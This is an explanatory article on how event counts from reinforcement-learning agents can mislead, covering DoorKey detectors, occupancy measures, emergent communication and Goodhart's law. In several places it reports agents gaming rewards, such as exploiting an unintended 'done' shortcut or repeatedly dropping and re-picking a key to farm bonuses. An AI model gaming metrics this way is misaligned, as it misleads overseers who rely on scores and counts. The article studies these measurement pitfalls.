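# What event counts reveal about an agent's strategy, and when they mislead

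## What is an event count, and what is it taken to show?

An event count is the number of times a defined change is recorded while an AI agent works, such as a key being picked up, a door being opened, a search tool being called, or an answer being flagged as cheating. People who train and test agents keep these counts alongside the score and treat them as evidence of what the agent is doing. They often read the counts correctly, but even a very small example shows how they can go wrong.

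### A key, a door and a goal

DoorKey is a task in MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds for research on reinforcement learning (training by reward). A wall with a locked door divides a small square grid into two rooms. The agent starts in one room, with a key somewhere in the same room, and the goal square is in the other. *Subgoal-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) lists the seven actions: move forward, turn left, turn right, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens and closes doors) and "done", which has no effect in this task. The agent observes only a seven-by-seven patch of squares in front of it.

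The *agent* is the system that observes a situation and chooses an action, and that training adjusts towards higher reward. Its *policy* is the rule, possibly a random one, that gives its action in each situation. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from the start until the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time. *Reward* is the number that training pushes up. In the version that Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, used, an episode lasts at most 640 steps, and reaching the goal at step $t$ pays

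$$1 - 0.9\,\frac{t}{640}.$$

An agent that arrives at step 20 gets a reward of about 0.97, one that arrives at step 320 gets 0.55, and one that never arrives gets nothing. The basic task gives no separate reward for the key or the door.

An *event* is a defined change, in the environment or in the agent's output, that a *detector* can register. In DoorKey, the detector is code that compares the grid before and after each step and adds one to a tally when the change fits the definition. An action that causes no such change is not an event. *Rank the Episodes* (2021) explains that nothing changes if the agent chooses "pick up" with no object in front of it. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) notes that in DoorKey, picking up the key works only from the few positions that face it, and opening the door works only when the agent holds the key and stands right in front of the door.

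So presses can far outnumber events. An agent that chooses uniformly among seven actions will press any given one about 91 times in a full 640-step episode. That figure is a *chance baseline*, the count that random choice would produce in the same conditions, and a count of 60 or 100 presses is hard to interpret without it. An *event rate* is a count divided by a stated denominator, such as steps or episodes. Five pick-ups in 20 steps is a much higher rate than five in 640 steps, though the counts are equal.

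People usually want to know the agent's *strategy*, meaning what its policy responds to and how its actions bring about its reward. Two policies with equal scores can follow different strategies, and the difference matters as soon as conditions change. People have to infer the strategy, because no detector records it directly.

### Why researchers count

Reward totals can't distinguish an agent that never finds the key in DoorKey from one that takes the key, opens the door and runs out of time one square short of the goal, because both score zero. A recording would show the difference, but recordings are slow to watch. Metoyer trained each agent for two million steps, and most settings had twenty agents. Two million steps is 3,125 episodes if every episode runs to the time limit, and more than 100,000 if the agent solves the task in 17 steps, the median length of the shortest solutions. A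 program can count events in all of these episodes with very little computation.

A plot of event counts over training shows when a behaviour first appears, and whether reward rises before, with or after it. It also helps to locate the step of a task that the agent is missing when reward stays flat.

*Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots* (2023) gives a small example of the first use. Its agents had to keep an energy level near a set point, and the paper plots the number of actions per episode below the average reward. One agent's reward improved from about episode 13,000, while its number of actions per episode stayed roughly the same. Longer episodes therefore could not explain the gain, and the paper concludes that the agent had learned to approach the set point.

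A group of Metoyer's DoorKey runs illustrates the second use. The agents in these runs had an unintended shortcut to reward, and almost none learned the task. Between 73% and 92% of their episodes included a key pick-up, but only 14% to 17% included a door opening. These two rates show that most of the failure occurred between picking up the key and opening the door, which the task reward alone does not show.

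### From the count to the strategy

The inference that needs examining is that if an event usually goes with reward and an agent produces it often, the agent is pursuing the goal the event stands for. In DoorKey, for example, agents that solve the task pick up keys, so an agent that picks up keys is taken to be on its way to the door.

An agent can't reach the goal without a key and an open door, so if it has never opened the door, it has never solved the task (provided the detector works). But an agent can pick up keys and open doors without ever reaching the goal. Counts are therefore better at ruling strategies out than at establishing them. A high count favours one strategy over another only to the extent that the other would have given a different count.

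The inference can fail in three ways. First, *different strategies can give equal counts*. Suppose the key was in the same corner in every training episode. One agent heads for any key it sees, while another walks to that corner and presses "pick up". Each logs one pick-up per episode, so their counts stay identical until someone moves the key.

A count can also rise without progress toward the goal *when the counted event is itself rewarded*. To speed up learning, a designer might give the agent a small bonus each time it picks up the key. The agent can then collect more bonuses by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again, which raises the count without opening the door.

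Finally, reward can come from a *non-target action*, which is one that the designer did not intend as a way to earn reward or that the chosen counts leave out. The shortcut in Metoyer's runs used the otherwise idle "done" action, which reset some internal quantities that the program used to compute part of the reward. Even an accurate count of keys and doors does not include uses of "done".

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

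The trouble with rewarded counts is older than most of machine learning. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each tended to choose the monetary aggregate whose relationship with nominal incomes had been most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart commented on this at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, saying that a regularity seen in statistics "will tend to collapse" once people lean on it to control something.

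In a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), Goodhart calls the remark "a humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He also grants that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have weakened the relationships anyway. But he was struck that, in most countries, the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregate that the central bank had targeted. That comparison is the real evidence for his remark, because the oil shock affected the other aggregates too.

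Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, came to a similar view while evaluating social programmes. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he presented at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, argues that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be to distort the activities it was meant to track. Campbell took his evidence seriously but called it predominantly anecdotal.

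Campbell also warned that making a measure the goal can harm the process it measures, a point missing from Goodhart's sentence. His example was school tests. Test scores may be a fair indicator of achievement under ordinary teaching, but once they become the goal of teaching, they lose that value and the teaching gets worse. Similarly, in the grid world, an agent that keeps dropping and retrieving the key inflates the pick-up count and uses up the steps it needed for the door.

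The best-known wording came later than either. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote in *‘Improving ratings’*, a comment on the spread of audit through British universities, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was drawing on Keith Hoskin, who had used nearly the same words a year earlier. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, argue that the sentence applies especially to machine learning, because training makes a measure the target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, divide the law into several mechanisms.

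Goodhart's law explains only some misleading counts. It applies when a regularity held and then broke under pressure. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, is explicit that the law concerns genuine statistical regularities that depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected, and treats spurious regularities as a real but separate worry. The corner key example meets neither condition. The count never separated the two agents' strategies, so there was no regularity to break, and nobody rewarded pick-ups or tried to raise their number. Different strategies can therefore give equal counts without any optimisation.

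Thomas and Uminsky describe a medical case with the same structure. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer searched electronic health records for the factors that best predict a stroke. Accidental injury, a benign breast lump and colonoscopy were among the strongest, though none of them makes sense as a cause. The records showed strokes only as billing codes, which a patient gets only by seeing a doctor and having the necessary tests. The model had therefore largely picked out people who use a lot of health care, which can happen without anyone gaming the codes.

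### The count depends on the detector

A billing code is also a detector, and the stroke case depends on what it registers. The definition of an event can affect a count just as much in a grid world. In DoorKey, Metoyer's detector registered any change in a door's open or locked state, so closing the door also counted as an "open" event. In KeyCorridor, the study's second task, the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. There the detector registered only changes from closed to open, and only for the door that was locked at the start. Reopening that door counted as another event.

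Now imagine an episode in which the agent presses "toggle" six times at bare floor, then opens the locked door with the key, closes it, opens it once more and walks to the goal. The number of "door openings" in this single episode depends on the rule:

| Rule | Count |
|---|---|
| Every press of "toggle" | 9 |
| Any change in the door's state (Metoyer, DoorKey) | 3 |
| Changes from closed to open (Metoyer, KeyCorridor) | 2 |
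| First opening only | 1 |
| Metoyer's DoorKey rule, during the first training episode | 0 |

The zero comes from a fault in the code. The program attached the detector before the environment's first reset, while the grid was still empty, so the detector missed all door events in the first episode of each of the sixteen parallel copies of the environment. Even the safe inference above, that an agent with no recorded door openings has not solved the task, therefore fails for those episodes. They are only sixteen out of thousands, but Metoyer, who reports the fault, warns against assuming that its effect was negligible.

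Attempts and successes are just as easy to confuse. Metoyer also replayed some trained agents that kept returning to the key, and the replay counters recorded averages of 137 to 184 pick-up attempts per episode while the agents were carrying nothing. The counters logged each attempt but not its result, so they don't show how many keys the agents picked up.

When people report the events, two detectors can also disagree because someone has a stake in the count. Thomas and Uminsky cite a study of English hospitals in the 2000s, when emergency departments had a target for waiting times. Official numbers showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey of patients, 69% said they were. The gap alone does not show which figure was more accurate, but the hospitals had a stake in the official one.

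Metoyer (2026) replaced the faulty detector in a follow-up study, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*. The new detector attaches after the reset, registers events on an episode's last step (where the old one skipped pick-ups and door changes), includes box openings, has a separate event for drops, and leaves out any pick-up that itself completes the task. Although the two studies share an author, a family of grid worlds and a learning algorithm, Metoyer concludes that their event counts are "not interchangeable". A fair comparison would require running one detector on both sets of episodes, and the first study's training logs do not hold enough information to recover the events its detector missed.

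## Why can different strategies produce the same counts?

Even if a detector registers every event exactly once, under a definition that everyone accepts, its counts can fit several strategies, because many patterns of behaviour add up to the same total. Reinforcement learning theory gives a way to say how many strategies fit the same counts.

### Counts as weighted sums

The usual mathematical model of an agent's task is a *Markov decision process*. It has a set $S$ of states, a set $A$ of actions, a probability distribution over starting states and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state. A state contains everything about the present that affects what happens next. In DoorKey, this includes the agent's position and direction, the key's position, and whether the door is open.

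The *occupancy measure* of a policy is a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define the entries for a policy $\pi$ as

$$\eta^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,P(s_t=s,\;a_t=a).$$

This is the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, where a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 gives later visits less weight. If every episode ends and $\gamma=1$, the entries are plain expected counts.

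Now take an event $E$, and let $w_E(s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ triggers it. For key pick-ups, $w_E$ is 1 when an empty-handed agent faces the key and chooses "pick up", and 0 everywhere else. The expected count of the event is then

$$C_E(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\eta^{\pi}(s,a)\,w_E(s,a).$$

Expected reward has the same form, with the reward for each pair in place of $w_E$. So event counts and scores are weighted sums over the same table and differ only in their weights.

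The table has $|S|\times|A|$ entries, where the bars stand for the number of states and actions. The entries can't all vary freely, because an agent can act in a state only as often as it arrives there. With $\mu$ for the starting distribution and $\tau$ for the transition probabilities, this gives one equation for each state $s'$:

$$\sum_{a}\eta^{\pi}(s',a)=\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}\tau(s'\mid s,a)\,\eta^{\pi}(s,a).$$

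Subtracting one dimension per state leaves at most $|S|(|A|-1)$ dimensions, the figure Karwowski and colleagues give. Their smallest example has two states and two actions, so the table has four entries but only two free dimensions, and the possible occupancy measures fill a polygon. Those that give an event the same expected count usually form a straight line across the polygon, and each point on that line corresponds to a policy with that expected count.

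In general, $k$ event counts impose at most $k$ linear constraints. A task with 500 states and seven actions can have up to 3,000 free dimensions, and ten counts would then leave at least 2,990 of them open. (This holds as long as some policy that tries every action in every state yields those counts.)

Counts of zero are an exception. No entry in the table is negative, so if a count is zero, every entry that contributes to it must be zero. One equation can therefore determine hundreds of entries. This is why knowing that the agent never opened the door constrains its strategy much more than knowing that it opened the door 40 times.

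If the reward is a weighted sum of events that the tester already counts, any two policies with the same expected counts also earn the same expected reward, so comparing their average scores won't distinguish them. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies this to inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. An imitator that matches the demonstrator's expected counts is sure to do as well as the demonstrator, even if nobody knows how the demonstrator weighs the events. But the primer also notes that, in general, many settings of the reward weights lead to imitators with the same counts, so matching the counts doesn't identify the demonstrator's weights.

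Even complete knowledge of an agent's policy would leave its goal uncertain, because several reward functions are typically compatible with a given policy, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An observer who infers a policy from counts, and then a goal from that policy, therefore faces ambiguity at both steps.

### Complete frequencies can hide memory

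Suppose a tester has logged so much behaviour that they know the whole occupancy measure, and not just a few sums over it. For every state that the agent visits, they can then calculate

$$\pi'(a\mid s)=\frac{\eta^{\pi}(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\eta^{\pi}(s,a')}.$$

The formula gives how often the agent takes each action in a given state. If the agent looks only at the current state, the formula recovers its policy. If the agent also uses its memory of earlier states, the formula still returns a *memoryless* policy, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. This memoryless policy has the same occupancy measure as the agent's real one. *The Fundamental Theorem*, a chapter of lecture notes on reinforcement learning theory, gives this result for any policy and any starting distribution in a finite process.

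Suppose a task has two steps. The agent first sees a lamp that is red or green with equal probability. It then enters a corridor, where the lamp is out of sight and has no further effect on the task, and turns left or right. One agent remembers the lamp and turns left after red and right after green. Another flips a coin in the corridor. Over 100 episodes, each agent sees about 50 red lamps and 50 green ones, and makes about 50 left turns and 50 right turns. Their counts are nearly the same, even though the lamp determines which way the first agent turns and has no influence on the second.

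A tester could tell the two agents apart by counting a different event, "left turn after a red lamp". It happens about 50 times with the remembering agent and 25 times with the coin-flipper. Counting such pairs amounts to adding the lamp's colour to the description of the corridor. But to choose this event, the tester must already suspect that the lamp matters, and an agent with a long memory could be using any part of its history.

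Changing the starting conditions can also distinguish these two agents. According to the lecture notes, the matching memoryless policy depends on the starting distribution. If the lamp is red 90% of the time, the remembering agent turns left in 90 of 100 episodes, while the coin-flipper still turns left in 50.

*Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* (2023) calls one version of this result the Derman–Strauch lemma. In that version, the substitute policy may also depend on the number of steps so far, and it reproduces the state-action frequencies at each step as well as the totals. So the agent's use of memory can't be detected from step-by-step frequencies either. According to *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs* (Laroche and Tachet Des Combes, 2023), textbooks have reported the equivalence for decades for countable sets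 of states and actions. The paper extends it to continuous sets and shows that it can fail when the occupancy is infinite, though discounting or a fixed time limit keeps the occupancy finite.

The theorem applies to more than exotic agents. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) lists several common cases outside the memoryless family, including ensembles of policies and policies that change while they collect data. For example, an ensemble that picks one of its members at the start of each episode has the same overall frequencies as some single memoryless policy, even if none of its members behaves like that policy.

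The theorem is about expected frequencies, so the raw recordings can still reveal an agent's strategy. In the lamp task, they show the remembering agent's rule within a few episodes. Reducing the recordings to a table of totals removes that information.

### Three strategies in a prisoner's dilemma

Counts can also conceal how an agent would act in states it never visits. The formula above is undefined for those states because it would divide zero by zero, and any behaviour in them fits the data equally well.

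The *prisoner's dilemma* makes this easy to see. In each round, two players independently choose to cooperate or to defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Let an agent play 100 rounds against a partner whose moves follow a fixed schedule, and consider three strategies:

- *Always cooperate.*
- *Tit for tat*: cooperate in the first round, then copy the partner's previous move.
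- *Defect for ever after one defection*: cooperate until the partner defects, then defect in every later round.

If the partner always cooperates, an agent following any of these strategies cooperates 100 times. The order of its moves and its score are also the same, so even a complete recording of the game doesn't show which strategy the agent is following. The strategies differ only in how they respond to a defection, and this partner never defects.

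If the partner defects once, in round 50, an agent that always cooperates still does so 100 times. A tit-for-tat agent defects in round 51 and then cooperates again, for a total of 99 cooperations. The unforgiving strategy cooperates through round 50 and defects in the remaining 50 rounds.

| Partner's behaviour | Always cooperate | Tit for tat | Defect for ever after one defection |
|---|---|---|---|
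| Cooperates in every round | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Defects once, in round 50 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| Defects once, in round 99 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Defects once, in round 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The last two rows show that timing also matters. After a defection in round 99, tit for tat and the unforgiving strategy both defect in the one remaining round. A defection in round 100 comes too late for any response. A single deviation can separate all the candidates, some of them or none, so testers who force deviations have to choose the moment carefully.

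### Opportunity and propensity

An agent that never retaliates in 100 rounds may be forgiving, or it may never have had anything to retaliate against. The count is zero in both cases because it depends on both how many opportunities the agent had and how likely it was to take each one. If an agent has $n$ opportunities and takes each with probability $p$, the expected count is $np$. An agent that takes 10% of 200 opportunities therefore has the same count, 20, as one that takes all of 20 opportunities.

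The occupancy measure divides in the same way:

$$\eta^{\pi}(s,a)=\eta^{\pi}(s)\,\pi(a\mid s),$$

where $\eta^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected number of visits to the state and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability of the action once the agent is there. A log that records only the events keeps the product and throws away both factors.

Dividing by the number of opportunities recovers the propensity. If the opportunities are independent, an agent with 20 events in 200 chances plausibly has a propensity of roughly 6–15%, while for an agent with 20 in 20, anything below about 86% is implausible. Dividing by episodes or steps would hide this difference if both agents played the same number of them. If there were no opportunities, the rate is undefined, not zero.

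Researchers also have to decide what counts as an opportunity. For a key pick-up in DoorKey, it could be every step of the episode, every step with the key in view, or every step on which an empty-handed agent faces the key. The narrowest denominator isolates the final decision but ignores how the agent reached the key. An agent that crosses the room to get to the key creates its own opportunity, which may be the most purposeful thing it does, yet it would get the same rate as an agent that wanders into the same spot and picks up the key. It therefore helps to report the number of opportunities along with the rate.

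### Comparing a count with chance

A rate of 10% may still be a lot or a little, depending on the chance baseline. For presses of a single action in a full DoorKey episode, that baseline was about 91. The standard deviation, which measures the typical spread around that average, is

$$\sqrt{640\times\tfrac{1}{7}\times\tfrac{6}{7}}\approx 8.9.$$

A count of 100 presses is unremarkable, since it lies about one standard deviation above the average. A count of 60 lies about three and a half standard deviations below the average, so the agent is very probably avoiding the action.

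The agents with 20 events each fall on opposite sides of the baseline. If each opportunity calls for one particular action out of the seven, a random agent would take about 29 of 200 opportunities. The agent that took 20 of 200 was therefore, if anything, slightly less inclined to act than a random agent, though a shortfall this large would occur by luck about one time in twenty. The other agent took all 20 of its opportunities, where a random agent would take only about 3, so it was clearly seeking the event.

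A tester can calculate the chance baseline for button presses, but normally has to measure the baseline for events by running a random agent and counting. This is because a random agent visits different places from a trained one and would seldom end up facing the key. Comparing the two agents' counts tests the whole behaviour, including the trip to the key. To test only the last decision, the tester can substitute random choices just at the moments when the trained agent had an opportunity. An agent can be far above chance in one comparison and at chance in the other.

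### How pooling can reverse a comparison

Opportunities also differ in difficulty, and adding them together can turn a comparison upside down. Imagine that two agents each play 1,000 episodes of a task like DoorKey. In some episodes the key is near the agent at the start, and in others it is far away. A tester counts the episodes in which each agent opens the door:

| | Key near | Key far | All episodes |
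|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95 of 100 (95%) | 270 of 900 (30%) | 365 of 1,000 (36.5%) |
| Agent B | 720 of 900 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 740 of 1,000 (74%) |

Agent A does better than Agent B whether the key is near or far, yet Agent B's success rate over all episodes is twice as high. Statisticians call such a reversal *Simpson's paradox*. It arises here because Agent A played mostly hard episodes and Agent B mostly easy ones, so the pooled rates largely reflect that mix. If each agent had faced equal numbers of near and far keys and kept its success rate on each, Agent A would have opened the door in 62.5% of episodes and Agent B in 50%.

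The reversal occurs even though the denominators are correct and both agents played the same number of episodes, so the tester has to compare the agents within each condition. If the agents had *chosen* which episodes to play, however, the mix would be part of their strategy. The pooled rate would then correctly describe the strategy's overall result, and the rates within each condition would describe the agents' skill.

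### Messages that nobody uses

Experiments on communication between agents show that a misleading statistic can be convincing. In research on *emergent communication*, agents learn by reward and can send each other symbols that initially have no meaning. Researchers want to know whether the agents come to use these symbols as a language. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) found agents whose messages revealed their own next actions, even though the agents receiving the messages almost entirely ignored them.

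The agents played *matrix games*, in which each player picks an action and a table gives each player's payoff for every combination. The tables were 2×2, 4×4 or 8×8, with 4, 6 and 10 possible messages respectively. In each round, one agent sent a message, the other saw it and replied, and then both acted at the same time. There was no penalty for sending messages, and both agents could see both players' payoffs. The agents' interests only partly overlapped.

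When the payoffs stayed the same in every round, the agents didn't learn to communicate. In games with some common interest, they settled on a single action. Lowe and colleagues suggest that an agent facing the same game every time can adapt to its opponent, so messages add little. The researchers therefore drew new payoffs at random for each round, and signs of communication appeared.

The main sign was *speaker consistency*. It measures how strongly an agent's message $m$ goes with its own next action $a$:

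$$SC=\sum_{a}\sum_{m}p(a,m)\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}.$$

Here $p(a,m)$ is the share of games in which the agent sent message $m$ and then took action $a$, so speaker consistency is computed entirely from event counts. It is the *mutual information* between messages and actions, which is zero if they are independent and, with natural logarithms and two actions, can't exceed 0.69. The trained agents averaged 0.20 in the 2×2 games, significantly more than agents with random messages. A plot of one pair's choices showed an agent clearly announcing its next action.

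To see whether the announcements mattered, Lowe and colleagues repeated the training but replaced each message with a random one before the other agent saw it. No message could now affect anyone. Speaker consistency stayed where it was:

| Training condition | 2×2 | 4×4 | 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Receiver sees random messages instead | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
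| Message output never trained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The last two rows show where the pattern came from. In the ordinary set-up, one neural network produced both the action and the message from the same internal layer. To choose actions well, the network learned to group situations in that layer by the action they called for. The message output used the same layer, so messages varied with the action even if nobody had trained the network to send useful ones. Giving messages and actions separate networks removed most of the effect. Lowe and colleagues write that it "completely disappears", which slightly overstates the result, since the value in the 4×4 games was still 0.124.

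This case also shows the limits of a chance baseline. The agents convincingly beat the random-message baseline, so their messages weren't noise. But the rival explanation was a by-product of shared machinery, and only a control that kept the machinery and cut the connection between the agents could test it.

### Measuring whether anyone listens

Lowe and colleagues separate two requirements for communication. *Positive signalling* means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. *Positive listening* means that a message changes what the agent receiving it does. The scrambled messages show that signalling can occur without listening, yet most of the measures that Lowe and colleagues found in the literature captured only signalling.

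One existing measure, *instantaneous coordination*, does include the receiver's behavior. It applies the speaker-consistency formula to one agent's message and the *other* agent's action, pooled over all games. Lowe and colleagues give an example in which pooling completely hides the receiver's dependence on the message, rather than reversing a difference as it did in the table of near and far keys. One agent always announces its action truthfully, and the other always chooses the best response. In about half of the random games the best response to a given announcement is the first action, and in the other half it is the second. Within each game the receiver relies on the message, but over all games it takes each action equally often after each message, so the measure is zero.

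Their alternative, the *causal influence of communication*, keeps the games apart and intervenes. For each test game, a program feeds the receiver every possible message in turn, with everything else fixed, and records how the probabilities of its actions change. It calculates the mutual information between message and action within that game, and then averages over games. Lowe and colleagues used 1,000 test games of each size:

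| Game | Average influence | Minimum (message has no effect) | Games within 2% of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 1.408 | 1.386 | 89.3% |
| 4×4 | 1.797 | 1.792 | 97.9% |
| 8×8 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 99.9% |

These values, like counts, need a baseline. Mutual information should be zero when a message has no effect, but the minimums here are well above zero. They equal the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of available messages, so the published values seem to contain a constant that grows with the size of the channel. The averages exceed the minimums by only 0.022, 0.005 and 0.000, so messages matter less in larger games, even though the averages themselves rise. The receivers in the 2×2 games did respond somewhat to messages, since influence exceeded the minimum by more than 2% in about one game in ten.

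An agent may ignore accurate information about its opponent because it can get most of that information elsewhere. Lowe and colleagues trained small networks to predict the opponent's action with and without the opponent's message. Leaving out the message didn't significantly reduce accuracy, which suggests that the payoff tables already contained most of the message's information about that action.

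The same pattern appeared when the agents remembered the previous five rounds and learned by a different algorithm. Lowe and colleagues think it could occur wherever actions and messages share layers of a network, but they don't claim it is common.

### What later work kept and changed

Later researchers have largely kept the distinction between signalling and listening, and have argued mainly about how to measure each. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) adopts it and adds examples of how appearances can mislead. In some experiments, agents conveyed information through the number of turns they took before ending a game, regardless of what their messages contained. Studying the content of the messages would have missed this signal, which a count of them would have detected.

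The survey also describes a pair of experiments in which the agents' success rate did not reveal their strategy. Agents learned to tell each other which of two photographs was the target, with photographs drawn from about 500 categories of object. Bouchacourt and Baroni then gave such agents blobs of random noise instead of photographs, and they did nearly as well. Their signals probably compared shallow visual properties of the two images, rather than naming the objects as one might suppose.

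Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, used measures of signalling and listening as extra training objectives to get agents to use the channel at all. They warn that most policies that score highly on these objectives don't earn much reward, because a message can be informative about irrelevant things and most ways of reacting to messages are harmful. To distinguish useful messages from those that merely have an influence, they also calculated how much more reward the best possible listener could earn with the speaker's current messages than the best possible listener without any.

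*Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls the listening requirement "a relatively weak demand" and adds a stricter version. The criticism is fair, and Lowe and colleagues partly anticipated it. They describe their own definitions as very loose and expect most agents to satisfy them to some degree, so they measure the degree.

*Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) has agents choose an action from their own observation, then choose again after receiving messages. It measures listening as the rate at which they replace a wrong choice with a right one. This excludes harmful reactions but brings back the problem of opportunity, because an agent that is right from the start has nothing to correct. The paper also changes the measure of signalling to account for silence. An agent that sends a message only when it takes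 a certain action in a certain state scores 1 on the new measure instead of 0.

The scale of causal influence also varies between papers. In *Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020), a value of 1.0 indicates a listener that is extremely sensitive to messages. On the scale used by Lowe and colleagues, 1.0 would be below the minimum for every game they tested. Because the baselines differ, values from the two papers are not directly comparable.

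### What counts can rule out

Counts can still eliminate candidate strategies decisively if a tester states the denominator, knows the baseline and has a definite list of candidates. In the prisoner's dilemma where the partner defects in round 50, for example, "always cooperate" would produce 100 cooperations and tit for tat would produce 99. Neither strategy could plausibly produce a count of 50, even if the agent made a random slip in 1% of rounds.

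The two strategies that predict 100 and 99 are harder to tell apart. With the same 1% rate of slips, the probability that an agent cooperates exactly 99 times is $0.99^{99}$, or about 37%, under both "always cooperate" and tit for tat, so a count of 99 provides no evidence for either over the other. But if the tester also knows that the single defection came in round 51, immediately after the partner's, the evidence favors tit for tat by 99 to 1. That exact sequence has a probability of about 37% under tit for tat and 0.37% under "always cooperate". Fitting strategies to whole sequences of choices uses this information about timing, which the total leaves out.

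Lowe and colleagues used their measure of influence to rule out a strategy in much the same way. If the agents had been exchanging information to raise their rewards, messages would have changed the receivers' actions. In most games they didn't, so this explanation failed, even though speaker consistency had seemed to support it.

A tester can rule out only the strategies on their list. Suppose the partner defects only in round 50. An agent that defects only in round 51 of every game, regardless of what its partner does, would match tit for tat in both the count and the timing. The tester would notice the difference only after thinking of that strategy or moving the partner's defection to another round.

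## Why does optimising a count weaken its link to the goal?

A count that describes a group of agents well can stop doing so once someone uses it to select or train agents. Suppose a company's robots carry parcels around a warehouse. Checking deliveries takes time, so the company counts barcode scans instead. A robot normally scans each parcel once, when it picks it up. The scan count is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Delivered parcels are the *true objective*, the outcome the company wants. At first, robots with more scans also deliver more parcels, but that can change in several ways once the company selects or rewards robots for their scans.

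### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "Goodhart effect" when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If, out of a thousand robots, the company keeps the ten with the most scans, it will get good robots but also favour those that had easy shifts. Their deliveries will be above average, but less exceptional than their scans. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect the most fundamental, and unavoidable with any inexact measure.

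In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes the count beyond the range in which anyone has observed its relationship to the goal. Scans and deliveries might rise together up to 60 scans an hour, but a robot that makes 200 an hour might move so fast that it drops parcels. The proxy may rest on a model that is too simple for the extremes, such as a straight line fitted to the start of a curve, or the process itself may change there. Measuring instruments can also fail. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read low in winds beyond their design limits, and an event detector could likewise miss scans that come too quickly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and adds that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

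*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a correlation without regard to what causes it. On busy days, robots make more scans and more deliveries because more parcels arrive. If the company makes them scan every parcel twice, the scan count doubles and deliveries stay the same. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for language models. Informative answers are longer, so longer answers may tend to be better, but selecting for length yields longer answers that are no better.

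*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party with different goals. A supplier that learns the company renews contracts based on scans could program its robots to scan the same box all night. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this category. The name comes from a story about colonial India, in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect the reward.

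An agent that learns by reward to rescan a box could be an example of either causal or adversarial Goodhart, depending on whether one sees the agent as the company's instrument or as a party with its own goals. In the cobra model, which fits training by reward quite closely, an incentive makes the metric part of the agent's goal, and the agent then raises the metric by changing something that used to be constant, such as the number of scans per parcel. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says its results probably don't capture adversarial effects, because its models were not powerful enough for adversarial strategies, and that its findings may not hold for models that are.

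### How much of a high score is error?

A simple model makes the regressional effect precise. Let the measure $M$ be the goal $G$ plus an error $\xi$:

$$M = G + \xi.$$

Suppose that $G$ and $\xi$ are independent and that both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If a robot has a measured score of 4, its expected goal value is 2. The reason is symmetry, since $G$ and $\xi$ have the same distribution and neither should account for more of the total than the other. More generally, for independent normal variables with mean 0,

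$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M=m]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}\,m.$$

As the score rises, its gap from the expected goal grows, but the expected goal also rises, so picking the highest scorer is still the best choice. But the scores become less useful for comparing the top candidates with each other. With equal variances, the correlation between measure and goal is 0.71 among all candidates, about 0.30 among the top 1%, and about 0.18 among the top one in a million. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that this correlation tends to zero as selection tightens, but extremely slowly.

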